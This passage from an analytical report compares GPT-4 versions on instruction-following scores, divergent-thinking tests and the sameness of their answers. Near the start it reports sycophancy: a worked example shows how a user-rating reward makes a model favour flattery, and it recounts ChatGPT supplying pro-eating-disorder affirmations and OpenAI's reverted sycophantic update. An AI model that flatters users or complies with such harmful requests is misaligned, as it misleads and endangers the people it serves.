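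An invented example shows how adding such a signal could make a model favour flattery. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering one 0.5 higher. With the main reward alone and β = 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would be candid 88% of the time under the RLHF optimum. If user ratings made up 40% of the total reward and the main reward 60%, the flattering answer's total reward would be 0.08 higher, and the model would be candid only 31% of the time.

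*The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT provided them. This answer was compliant by the definition used here, because it did exactly what the user asked, and it would have passed a test of instruction-following.

OpenAI's own checks were mostly positive. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company decided to trust the favourable numbers. It had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. Restoring the previous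 version then took about a day. OpenAI later said that launching the model had been the wrong decision.

This is the only GPT-4 update for which OpenAI has publicly linked a specific feedback signal to a change for the worse, though it couldn't separate the signal's effect from the effects of the other changes.

### Whether compliance rose steadily

Between June 2023 and April 2025, GPT-4's IFEval scores were flat, then rose, stayed level through 2024, and rose again with GPT-4.5. Scores clearly rose over the whole period, but the details are less certain because the scores come from different testers. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its 81.0% for GPT-4o is a strict or a loose score. If it is strict, GPT-4o was level with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, but if it is loose, GPT-4o was a few points behind that version's loose score of 84.5%. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is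 more reliable because OpenAI tested both.

None of these sources gives an IFEval score for the March 2023 snapshot, so we can't place the losses Chen and colleagues found on the IFEval scale. The snapshot may have been better or worse overall than its successor, depending on how much weight we give to written reasoning, set formats and clean code.

Higher scores also don't measure how much human feedback a version received. GPT-4.5 was a larger model, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow certain code-editing formats and to pick out information from earlier messages. IFEval's prompts have been public since November 2023, so later models may have seen them in training. And because a program can check whether a response follows the instructions, a developer can reward a model for obeying them without asking people which answer is better.

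## Creativity test scores and creative writing across GPT-4 versions

Later versions of GPT-4 followed instructions better overall, and their scores on creativity tests did not consistently fall. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower than the original GPT-4 on a test that asks for ten unrelated words, but GPT-4.5 scored much higher than GPT-4o. A second test, which asks for new uses of everyday objects, showed no decline. These results do not show that human feedback caused the lower scores. The word test is also a poor measure of variety, because a model can score well while giving almost the same list every time.

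### The two tests

Psychologists use both tests to measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas for an open-ended problem. In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), test-takers try to name ten English nouns that are as different from each other as possible in all their meanings and uses. The rules exclude proper names and technical terms.

The scoring program represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers based on which other words appear near it in a huge collection of text. Words from similar contexts, such as "shoes" and "soccer", have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is therefore higher for related words and near zero for unrelated ones. The standard score uses the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs:

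DAT = (100/21) · Σ [1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)]

The score is the average distance across all pairs of words, multiplied by 100. Most scores fall between 50 and 100.

Suppose a list has three words, "ocean", "ship" and "mustard", and the cosines (invented here) are 0.55 for ocean and ship, 0.10 for ocean and mustard, and 0.05 for ship and mustard. The distances are then 0.45, 0.90 and 0.95, which average about 0.77, so the list scores 77. If "verdict" replaces "ship", with a cosine of 0.05 to "ocean" and 0 to "mustard", the distances become 0.95, 0.90 and 1.00, and the score rises to 95.

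In the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), test-takers name creative uses for a common object. For a brick, building a house would score low and holding down papers would score higher. Human raters used to score the answers, but researchers now often use software that measures how far an answer is from the object in meaning, or a language model that estimates how original people would find it. The AUT therefore comes closer to measuring originality than the DAT, which is scored only on distances within a single list.

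Neither test measures all of creativity, even in people. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which divergent thinking had an average correlation of only 0.27 with other measures related to creativity. Neither test involves choosing the best idea or developing it into a finished piece of work.

### GPT-4 Turbo's lower score

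*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It compared the DAT scores of 100,000 people with those of a range of models, each of which wrote 500 lists in separate conversations. On average, GPT-4 scored higher than the human sample and clearly higher than GPT-4 Turbo. In a wider comparison of models released up to June 2025, several beat the average person, but none reached the average of the more creative half of the human sample.

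The researchers also compared versions of GPT-4 and concluded that newer ones did not consistently do better. The 2024 preprint by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues lists the models compared: the March, June and November 2023 snapshots and an undated GPT-4 Turbo model. The oldest, the March 2023 snapshot, had the highest average.

The lower creativity score in June is more informative than GPT-4 Turbo's lower score, because the March and June snapshots are more closely matched. The June version also ignored several instructions that the March version had followed, so its lower score doesn't suggest a trade-off between creativity and compliance.

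Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's efforts to make GPT-4 Turbo cheaper or more efficient may have made its answers more repetitive. This fits the model's lower price, but the researchers couldn't test it because they had no information about the model's size or design. Elsewhere they mentioned research suggesting that alignment, which includes training on human feedback, can reduce diversity, but they didn't use it to explain GPT-4 Turbo's result.

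### High scores from repeated words

GPT-4 Turbo used the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, so two of its lists picked at random would both contain "ocean" more than 80% of the time. People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists, so two people would both use it in about one of every 5,000 pairs.

The original GPT-4 was also repetitive despite its high score. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. The DAT scores each list separately, so a model that gave the same high-scoring list 500 times would still get a high average.

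Chen and Ding (2023) came close to testing this extreme case in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*. They ran GPT-4 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. With a fixed prompt, this should produce the same list every time, yet GPT-4 still outscored 96% of people.

Narrowing can therefore raise or lower a DAT score. Suppose a model writes one list half the time and another list the other half, and the lists score 90 and 70, for an average of 80. If feedback training makes it write only the first list, the average rises to 90. If it writes only the second, the average falls to 70. Its variety falls equally in both cases. GPT-4 Turbo's lower score doesn't show that it was less varied than GPT-4, although its repeated use of "ocean" suggests that it was.

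Two studies found different effects of temperature on GPT-4's scores. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 and then 1.5, GPT-4 repeated fewer words and its average DAT score rose, reaching 85.6 at the highest setting. Chen and Ding found that random sampling and higher temperatures improved other models' scores but not GPT-4's, and made results less stable. The teams may have used different GPT-4 versions or prompts. If two versions are tested at different temperatures, a difference in their scores could come from sampling rather than a change in the model.

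### The reported fall of 43 to 49%

In February 2025, Haase and colleagues gave the DAT to 14 models, including GPT-4o and a preview of GPT-4.5. Each model wrote 100 lists from a prompt that named the test and 100 from one that didn't. The researchers converted the scores to percentiles using results from 8,907 people. They then gave the models the AUT, with one prompt asking for practical uses and another encouraging silly or strange ones.

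The table shows the average percentiles for the main prompts, which named the DAT and encouraged unusual uses in the AUT. It includes o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta.

| Model | DAT percentile | AUT percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 78 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 75 | 69 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 71 |

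The two tests rank the models almost in reverse. GPT-4o was below the average person on the DAT but had the best AUT average of all 14 models. GPT-4.5 was far ahead of GPT-4o on the DAT but behind it on the AUT. If successive rounds of feedback had steadily reduced a general creative ability, we would expect the two rankings to be more similar. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o on the DAT also fits this idea poorly, because OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4.5's post-training as well as its pretraining. Llama 3.3, the top scorer on the DAT, was also instruction-trained, so such training doesn't rule out a high score.

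Haase and colleagues compared GPT-4o's result with two earlier tests of GPT-4. In 2023, Cropley collected 102 lists with an average percentile of 82.5. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) collected 151 lists with an average raw score of 84.6, well above their human participants' 77.0. GPT-4o's average raw score was 77.3. Both differences were much too large to be due to chance.

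The University of Essex, where Hanel works, publicized the results in a press release, *AI creativity may have peaked and could be getting worse* (2025). The university said that GPT-4's performance had "dropped by 43-49%" over 18 to 24 months, and that the decline came after GPT-4o was introduced in May 2024. This is misleading for several reasons.

The 2023 tests used GPT-4, while the 2025 test used GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced as a new model. Haase and colleagues treated the two as the same model, but a lower score for GPT-4o than for GPT-4 doesn't show that a single model got worse. They also tested GPT-4o only once, so they can't date a decline to May 2024.

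The percentages seem to come from percentile ranks. They can't come from the raw score, which fell by only 8.5%, from 84.6 to 77.3. A fall from the 82.5th percentile to the 43rd is a 48% drop if we treat a percentile as a quantity, which is within the university's range. But a percentile gives a position among other people, and near the middle a small change in score can move a model past many of them.

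Percentiles also depend on who took the test. GPT-4's best average in the Bellemare-Pepin study, 85.6, was higher than 72% of the human scores. The people in that study chose to take the test after hearing about it from the news, social media or friends. Hubert and colleagues paid people on a research website, and these participants scored lower. If their scores were spread roughly in a bell curve, 85.6 would have been higher than about nine in ten of them, and GPT-4o's 77.3 would have been slightly above average. Across the tests described here, GPT-4 reportedly scored higher than anywhere from 72% to 96% of people. Because the human samples, settings and perhaps model snapshots differ, it is unsafe to compare percentiles from separate studies. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, a 2026 paper that reviews comparisons of people and models, similarly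 attributes their contradictory results to differences in method.

The prompts and settings also differed. Hubert and colleagues typed the instructions they had given people into ChatGPT. Haase and colleagues used the API with default settings and a differently worded prompt that demanded ten words with no explanation. Prompt wording can greatly affect scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 dropped from the 78th percentile to the 49th when the prompt didn't name the test. GPT-4o dropped only from the 43rd to the 37th, so whether the prompt names the test probably doesn't explain its low score, but nobody gave GPT-4o the exact 2023 prompt in ChatGPT.

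The press release also stated that GPT-4.5 "came out on top". GPT-4.5 led the OpenAI models on the DAT, but five models from other developers scored higher, and it ranked tenth of 14 on the AUT.

AUT scores showed no sign of a decline. In March 2023, two of the same researchers had asked GPT-4 for uses of pants, a ball, a tyre, a fork and a toothbrush, and its answers had an average originality score of 3.22, compared with 3.67 in 2025. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only five objects the comparison could easily have missed a real change.

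Haase and colleagues suggested in the published version of their paper that the DAT score was lower because recent efforts to stop models from making things up might also have limited unusual associations. Such efforts can include feedback training, so this is closer to a post-training explanation than the cost savings that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues proposed. Neither team tested its suggestion.

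### Model size as another explanation

If GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were smaller than GPT-4, their size might explain their scores. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested how scores vary with size in 35 models from ten families. The models ranged from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Each model wrote 700 DAT lists. Larger models generally scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. The same pattern appeared at different temperatures and in a second task, writing plot summaries for 250 real films.

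The team fitted a curve to the DAT scores that also allowed for differences between families. With L as the base-10 logarithm of a model's size in billions of parameters, the part of the predicted score that depends on size is

11.37·L − 2.87·L²

The curve rises by 8.5 points from one billion parameters to ten billion, and by only 2.8 more from ten billion to 100 billion. It peaks at about 100 billion and then falls by 3 points at a trillion. A curve of this shape has to turn down somewhere, so the fall may come partly from the choice of formula.

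On this curve, size probably doesn't explain the whole gap of about 7 points between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025. A model with 100 billion parameters would have to shrink to about 2.5 billion to lose that much. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, but Microsoft said it matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, which would have been very unlikely for a model that small. The calculation is rough because Zhuo and colleagues scored all ten words instead of seven, and a pattern across many developers' models may not hold within OpenAI's.

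At the same size, a Mistral model scored about 12.5 points higher than a Qwen model, more than the gain from increasing size from one billion to ten billion parameters. The two developers' choices of training data, design and post-training evidently affected the score a great deal, though the study can't separate their effects.

The evidence on GPT-4 is limited. Only two of the 35 models were GPT-4 versions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and their sizes were outside estimates, as were those of all the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The main result held when the researchers excluded those two companies' models. They also noted that larger models typically go through more post-training, including RLHF, so feedback training rather than size could explain some of the levelling-off. Other possible causes they named were a shortage of new training text and designs that use only part of a large model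 for each task.

### How compliance affects the scores

The DAT is partly a test of whether a model follows instructions. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also gave the models a simpler prompt, "make a list of 10 words", and every model scored higher with the full DAT instructions. A model that overlooked the request for words as different as possible would therefore get a low score even if it could have written a better list. Adding a strategy to the prompt also changed GPT-4's score, which rose when the model was told to vary the origins of its words and fell when it was told to use opposites, since words such as "light" and "darkness" are close in meaning.

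The same researchers discarded lists with too few valid words. They found that models with lower scores also tended to fail to follow the instructions more often. Discarding the invalid lists hides these failures and can distort comparisons between versions. Suppose an older version writes 60 valid lists out of 100, with an average score of 82. A newer version writes equally good lists in those 60 cases and also writes valid lists in the other 40, with an average of 72. Its overall average is 78, which is 4 points lower than the older version's, even though it did equally well in 60 cases and better in the other 40.

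This probably had little effect on the GPT-4 results. In the tests by Hubert and colleagues, GPT-4's lists contained an average of 9.97 valid words out of ten, compared with 9.72 for people, so better compliance could hardly have changed the average. The effect matters more in comparisons with weak or base models, which break the rules more often.

GPT-4o's average score on the AUT rose from the 61st percentile to the 78th when Haase and colleagues encouraged silly or strange ideas instead of practical ones. This was the largest gain of any model they tested, so GPT-4o's first place on the test may be partly due to its responsiveness to instructions. Users who don't ask for unusual ideas may get more ordinary ones.

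For these reasons, compliance and creativity scores can rise together. GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on the DAT and on every instruction-following test that OpenAI reported for both models. The first GPT-4 Turbo had about the same IFEval score as the June 2023 snapshot, while GPT-4 Turbo's DAT score was lower than GPT-4's. These comparisons don't support the idea that each gain in compliance made GPT-4 less creative. They don't rule out a smaller loss of creativity either, because a larger model or better pretraining could raise both scores and hide it.

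### Stories and poems

The DAT asks only for a list of nouns, so Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, a small open model, each write 100 haikus, 100 film synopses and 100 very short stories. They scored the texts by the average distance in meaning between the words, a measure that agrees fairly well with people's ratings of short human-written stories. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all three kinds of writing. Human writers scored higher than both on haikus and synopses, the two forms for which the researchers had human examples. The comparison didn't include GPT-4 Turbo, so it doesn't show whether that model's lower DAT score carried over to fiction.

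Scoring by distance can also penalize a model for keeping to the conventions of a form. Haikus traditionally deal with nature, and GPT-4's stayed close to that theme. The human haikus strayed further from it, which may be part of the reason they scored higher. Compliance may therefore lower the score on haikus, unlike on the DAT.

OpenAI said its GPT-4o update of 20 November 2024 improved creative writing, with more natural prose that was better suited to its audience. The claim concerns quality, and perhaps compliance with what the user wants. It doesn't conflict with a low DAT score, because natural prose can still tell a familiar story. Haase and colleagues tested GPT-4o three months after the update, but they don't say which snapshot they used, though they give dates for the two Claude models, so their result can't be used to tell whether the update changed GPT-4o's score. Researchers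 could still find out by testing the August and November 2024 snapshots, which are both still available.

Ratings by readers who don't know who wrote a text are better evidence about prose than creativity test scores. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a contest in which GPT-4 and the novelist Patricio Pron wrote synopses for titles. Six experts rated 120 texts each on several aspects of creativity. GPT-4 rarely matched Pron. It did better in English than in Spanish, and its scores rose significantly when it worked from human-written titles instead of its own. Some of its weakness therefore lay in choosing what to write about, which a user's prompt can partly make up for.

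The experts also got better at recognizing GPT-4's texts as they read more of them, which suggests that its style was consistent enough to learn. Quality ratings of individual texts would miss this sign of low variety. The contest involved only one human author and one GPT-4 version, so it can't show how GPT-4's writing changed over time.

Readers can also judge compliance separately from quality. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) used GPT-4 Turbo as its AI writer, and its questionnaire has separate questions on how well a story addresses the core requirements of its prompt and how good the story is overall. If several GPT-4 versions wrote stories from the same prompts, and readers answered both questions without knowing which version wrote each story, the ratings could show whether a version's prose had improved or it had only become better at following prompts.

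## Sameness of answers across GPT-4 versions

Later GPT-4 versions gave answers slightly closer to those of other companies' models, but the difference is small and could be due to chance. Repetition didn't increase steadily from one version to the next. GPT-4o's one-word answers varied more than GPT-4 Turbo's, while GPT-4.1's varied about as little as GPT-4 Turbo's. In longer answers, the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o repeated itself more than three earlier snapshots, though a more uniform style could explain part of this.

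### Repetition and agreement with other models

A model can repeat itself without resembling other models, for example if it is the only one that always has a gull narrate its lighthouse stories. If every company's model instead switches between rescues, ghost stories and letters home, each model's stories vary more, but a user who tries a second assistant will get the same three plots.

GPT-4 Turbo's frequent use of "ocean" in the word-association test is an example of repetition, which is measured by collecting many answers from one model to the same prompt. Measuring agreement requires answers from many models.

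### How the One-Word Census works

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, measured both on the same answers. The census sent 96 prompts to 105 models from more than twenty developers, eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1. All the prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," except for one, "Pick a word." A program counted exact matches, so the results don't depend on a judging model or on estimates of similarity in meaning.

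The models often gave the same answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees they named, and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the models could pick any English word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Only 14 categories had a top answer that was also the most frequent in ordinary text, so the models weren't simply choosing common words. For example, "potato" is more frequent than "carrot", but only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers were "potato".

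Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, which is higher for answers that other models rarely give:

s(a) = −log₂[(n(a) + 1)/(N + V)]

Here n(a) is the number of times the other models gave the answer a, and N is the total number of answers they gave. V is the number of different answers in the category, including those of the model being scored. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, in bits. A score one bit higher means the model's answers are typically half as likely among the other models.

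Suppose the other models' outputs were 90 oaks, 7 maples and 3 willows, and the outputs of the model being scored are six oaks, one maple and one baobab. There are four different answers, so N + V is 104. Each oak scores −log₂(91/104), or 0.19 bits. The maple scores 3.70 and the baobab 6.70. The eight answers average 1.44 bits.

A model that output "baobab" all eight times would score 6.70 bits even though its answer never varied. Parikh therefore reported repetition separately, as the number of different answers divided by the number of runs. This is 3/8, or 38%, for the model in the example and 1/8, or 12.5%, for the one that always outputs "baobab".

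### Scores for OpenAI's models

The table gives the scores of selected OpenAI models in order of release. Lower surprisal means closer agreement with other models.

| Model | Surprisal (bits) | 90% interval | Different answers per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.06 | 1.83–2.31 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.70 | 1.45–1.97 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1.63 | 1.43–1.84 | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.92 | 1.69–2.16 | 25% |
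| GPT-4.1 | 1.43 | 1.23–1.63 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.28–1.67 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.94 | 1.70–2.20 | 23% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 | 1.09–1.41 | 21% |

Among the three full-size GPT-4 models, surprisal fell with each release. It fell by 0.27 bits in total from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1's answers were typically about 1.2 times as likely among the other models as GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o differed from the most common answer 38% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1.

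Repetition shows no such trend. In eight runs, GPT-4 Turbo gave an average of 1.8 different answers, GPT-4o 2.2 and GPT-4.1 1.7. GPT-4o varied more than GPT-4 Turbo but agreed slightly more with other models. This can happen because models that avoid the most common answer usually choose the same alternative. For example, when models didn't name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91% of the time.

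The census omits GPT-4.5 and the original GPT-4, so it can't show whether the 2023 snapshots were more distinctive than GPT-4 Turbo, or whether the larger GPT-4.5 broke the pattern. OpenAI was due to shut down the June 2023 snapshot a few weeks after Parikh finished collecting answers, so it may be too late to add it. The scorecard also lists GPT-4o without a snapshot date, although GPT-4o's snapshots differ.

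The later GPT models don't continue the decline steadily. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any GPT-4 model in the census, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored lower than all of them. Across all 16 GPT models, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.47. With so few models, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time. Surprisal also tended to fall in Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen, but it rose in several of Anthropic's newest Claude models. When Parikh compared only models of similar rank, such as flagships with flagships, the overall trend across six developers was no longer significant.

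Default settings complicate comparisons with the newer models. When Parikh switched off written reasoning in the 25 models that allow it, their average surprisal rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have no reasoning mode, so this setting doesn't affect comparisons among them.

### Whether the decline could be chance

The published 90% intervals extend about 1.645 standard errors on each side, so the standard error is about 0.16 bits for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.12 for GPT-4.1. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.16² + 0.12²), or 0.20 bits. The gap of 0.27 bits is then about 1.4 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would appear about 18% of the time if the models did not differ.

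The two models' errors aren't independent, because both models answered the same prompts. Both score low on deserts, where nearly every model names the Sahara, and higher on virtues, where answers vary much more. The published intervals include these differences between categories, which are unrelated to the difference between the models.

A better test would subtract one model's score from the other's within each category and then average the 96 differences, which would cancel out the variation the two models share. If their category scores had a correlation of 0.7, the standard error would fall to about 0.11 bits, and the same gap would be about 2.4 standard errors.

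Parikh ran a paired test on two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are 0.34 bits apart. That gap is only 1.8 standard errors if their intervals are treated as independent. The paired test shuffled the two models' labels within each category 10,000 times, and a gap that large appeared in fewer than one in a thousand shuffles. Parikh has published all the answers, so anyone could run the same test on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1.

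### Comparison with people

The models agreed with one another more than people did. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first examples listed by US undergraduates in a study from around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. When listing fruits, 14% of the students put orange first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were oranges.

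Each person answered once and each model eight times, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full data on people, the top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The people were all from one group of students, and a broader sample would probably have varied more. The comparison groups the models together, with no separate result for GPT-4.

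### When open models move towards the common answers

Parikh also gave the prompts to checkpoints of four open models, 20 times each. The table shows the surprisal at each stage, followed by the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1, 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
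| Olmo 3, 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 6.81 (15%) | Not tested | Not tested | 3.57 (40%), finished model |

SFT produced the largest change in all three models with intermediate checkpoints. It accounted for 92% of the total fall in the larger Olmo model and 81% in the smaller one. In Tulu 3, DPO and reinforcement learning moved the answers slightly away from the common ones.

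Part of the effect of SFT is that the model learns to answer the prompt instead of continuing it. To control for this, Parikh compared the probabilities each model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT didn't raise this share. This agrees with Fortier and colleagues' finding that SFT brings out favourites the base model already has.

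"Serendipity" seems to be an exception. The larger Olmo base model never produced it in 199 valid answers to "Pick a word", but after SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. The share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Parikh found the word in 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of these contained the output of an imaginary random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. The examples may have taught the model to favour the word, but Parikh didn't test this by retraining the model without them.

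If GPT-4.1 really is more conventional than GPT-4 Turbo, new example answers could therefore be the cause, even without more feedback training. Further training can also make a model less conventional. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same base model, but V3.2 scored 3.23 bits and V3-0324 only 1.61, a gap six times the one between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1. Much of the gap came from V3.2 sampling more widely, since at a temperature of 0 V3.2 scored 2.03 and V3-0324 scored 1.48.

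### Repetition in longer answers

One-word answers can't show whether a model repeats itself in longer writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested longer answers to 100 open-ended requests from real ChatGPT users, such as one for a social media page motto. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times at temperature 1. The researchers used sentence embeddings to calculate the average similarity between pairs of answers, where 1 means identical. Across 25 leading models, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

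Their full results include four dated GPT-4 snapshots, so they are more useful than the census for comparing versions. The last two columns show how similar each snapshot's answers were to those of two models from other companies.

| Snapshot | Similarity among its own answers | Requests averaging above 0.8 | Similarity to DeepSeek-V3 | Similarity to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 0.859 | 82 of 100 | 0.790 | 0.745 |
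| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.855 | 76 of 100 | 0.807 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.861 | 81 of 100 | 0.806 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 0.882 | 87 of 100 | 0.814 | 0.751 |

The first three snapshots repeated themselves about equally, but the November snapshot, which OpenAI had promoted for its creative writing, repeated itself more. Its answers became slightly more similar to DeepSeek-V3's and hardly more similar to Claude's, so the increase was mainly in self-repetition rather than agreement with other models.

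Jiang and colleagues' data are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of GPT-4o updates, but they show only one clear increase in sameness, reported without a margin of error. OpenAI hasn't said which part of its training changed between August and November.

### What the similarity scores leave unclear

Any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so a similarity of 0.88 doesn't necessarily mean they are nearly identical. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt would exceed that range.

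They obtained the original answers of 43 open models and looked for pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program sorted the ideas. In the original work, about 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains after the stricter comparison. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers as "only a reference for the similarity scale".

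The reanalysis also corrects the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in the 43 models' answers, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The rest were spread over many rare images. The answers were still highly concentrated, but around one idea instead of two. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics the team tried with newer models.

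Neither team has a human baseline. People might favour the river too, since it is a very old metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but didn't use the results, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

The reanalysis doesn't cover GPT-4, since its 43 models were all open, but the same doubt applies to the November increase. If two GPT-4o answers had a similarity of 0.90 when they shared an idea and 0.71 when they didn't, August's average of 0.861 would mean that about 20% of pairs contained different ideas, and November's 0.882 would mean about 10%. But the update could instead have made only the formatting and tone more uniform, raising the similarity of both kinds of pair by 0.021. The average would then have risen by the same amount with no change in ideas.

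Jiang and colleagues also looked for a cause in reward models. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with the scores from six reward models. The scores matched the ratings less closely among answers that people rated about equally. If a reward model gives such answers different scores, RLHF will favour some of them even though people rate them about the same. However, correlations tend to weaken when the answers differ less in quality, so part of this result may be a statistical effect.

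### Counting answers that add something new

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, counted two answers as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, rather than using a similarity threshold. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer. The researchers judged 1,100 pairs of answers themselves and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with their judgments on 79% of the remaining 100.

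GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct answers in ten tries, and GPT-4o mini gave 2.65. When asked to name a dappled-gray filly, GPT-4o suggested "Silver Mist" or "Silvermist" in three of five published answers, and "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist" in the other two. It recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five published answers about the best car to buy in 2023.

Varied answers aren't useful if they're bad, so the benchmark also has a utility score. This is a weighted average of the answers' quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, with repeated answers counted as zero. Each answer has 80% of the weight of the one before, because a user may stop asking. Ten copies of an answer with a quality of 8 would have a utility of 1.8. If the first three answers were distinct, each with a quality of 8, and the rest were repeats, the utility would be 4.4.

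GPT-4o scored 3.27 for utility and GPT-4o mini scored 3.11. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave 6.74 distinct answers but scored only 2.81 for utility because many of them were poor. GPT-4o was therefore more useful to a user with average patience, despite its less varied answers.

Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most leading models. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledged, a consistent answer can still be right. One person would probably recommend the same car every time, even though eight people might recommend several. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only GPT-4 models tested, so the test can't show a change between versions.

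### Distances between companies' models over time

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) examined whether models from different companies are becoming more alike. They tested 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model listed alternative uses for ten everyday objects and answered the 100 user requests that Jiang and colleagues had used.

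The researchers divided the models into nine groups by release date. Within each group, they measured the distance in meaning (1 minus the similarity) between answers from different providers. For the alternative uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. For the user requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To keep providers with many models from dominating, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each group. The distance fell in every repetition.

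This is good evidence that the downward trend doesn't depend on which models represent each company, but weaker evidence that the models' ideas are converging. The researchers compared each list of uses as a single text, so similar formatting or length could also have reduced the distance between lists. Every repetition used the same ten objects, so the result might not hold for others.

The decline is also compatible with GPT-4's steady originality scores on the alternative uses test, because several models can suggest the same unusual use for a brick.

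The results don't show whether GPT-4's own answers became more alike. Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per model to each prompt, so they couldn't measure repetition. They also compared each model only with other providers' models released around the same time, never one GPT-4 version with another. A fall in the average distance could therefore come from changes in any of the 12 companies' models.

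## Methods that aim to keep both compliance and variety

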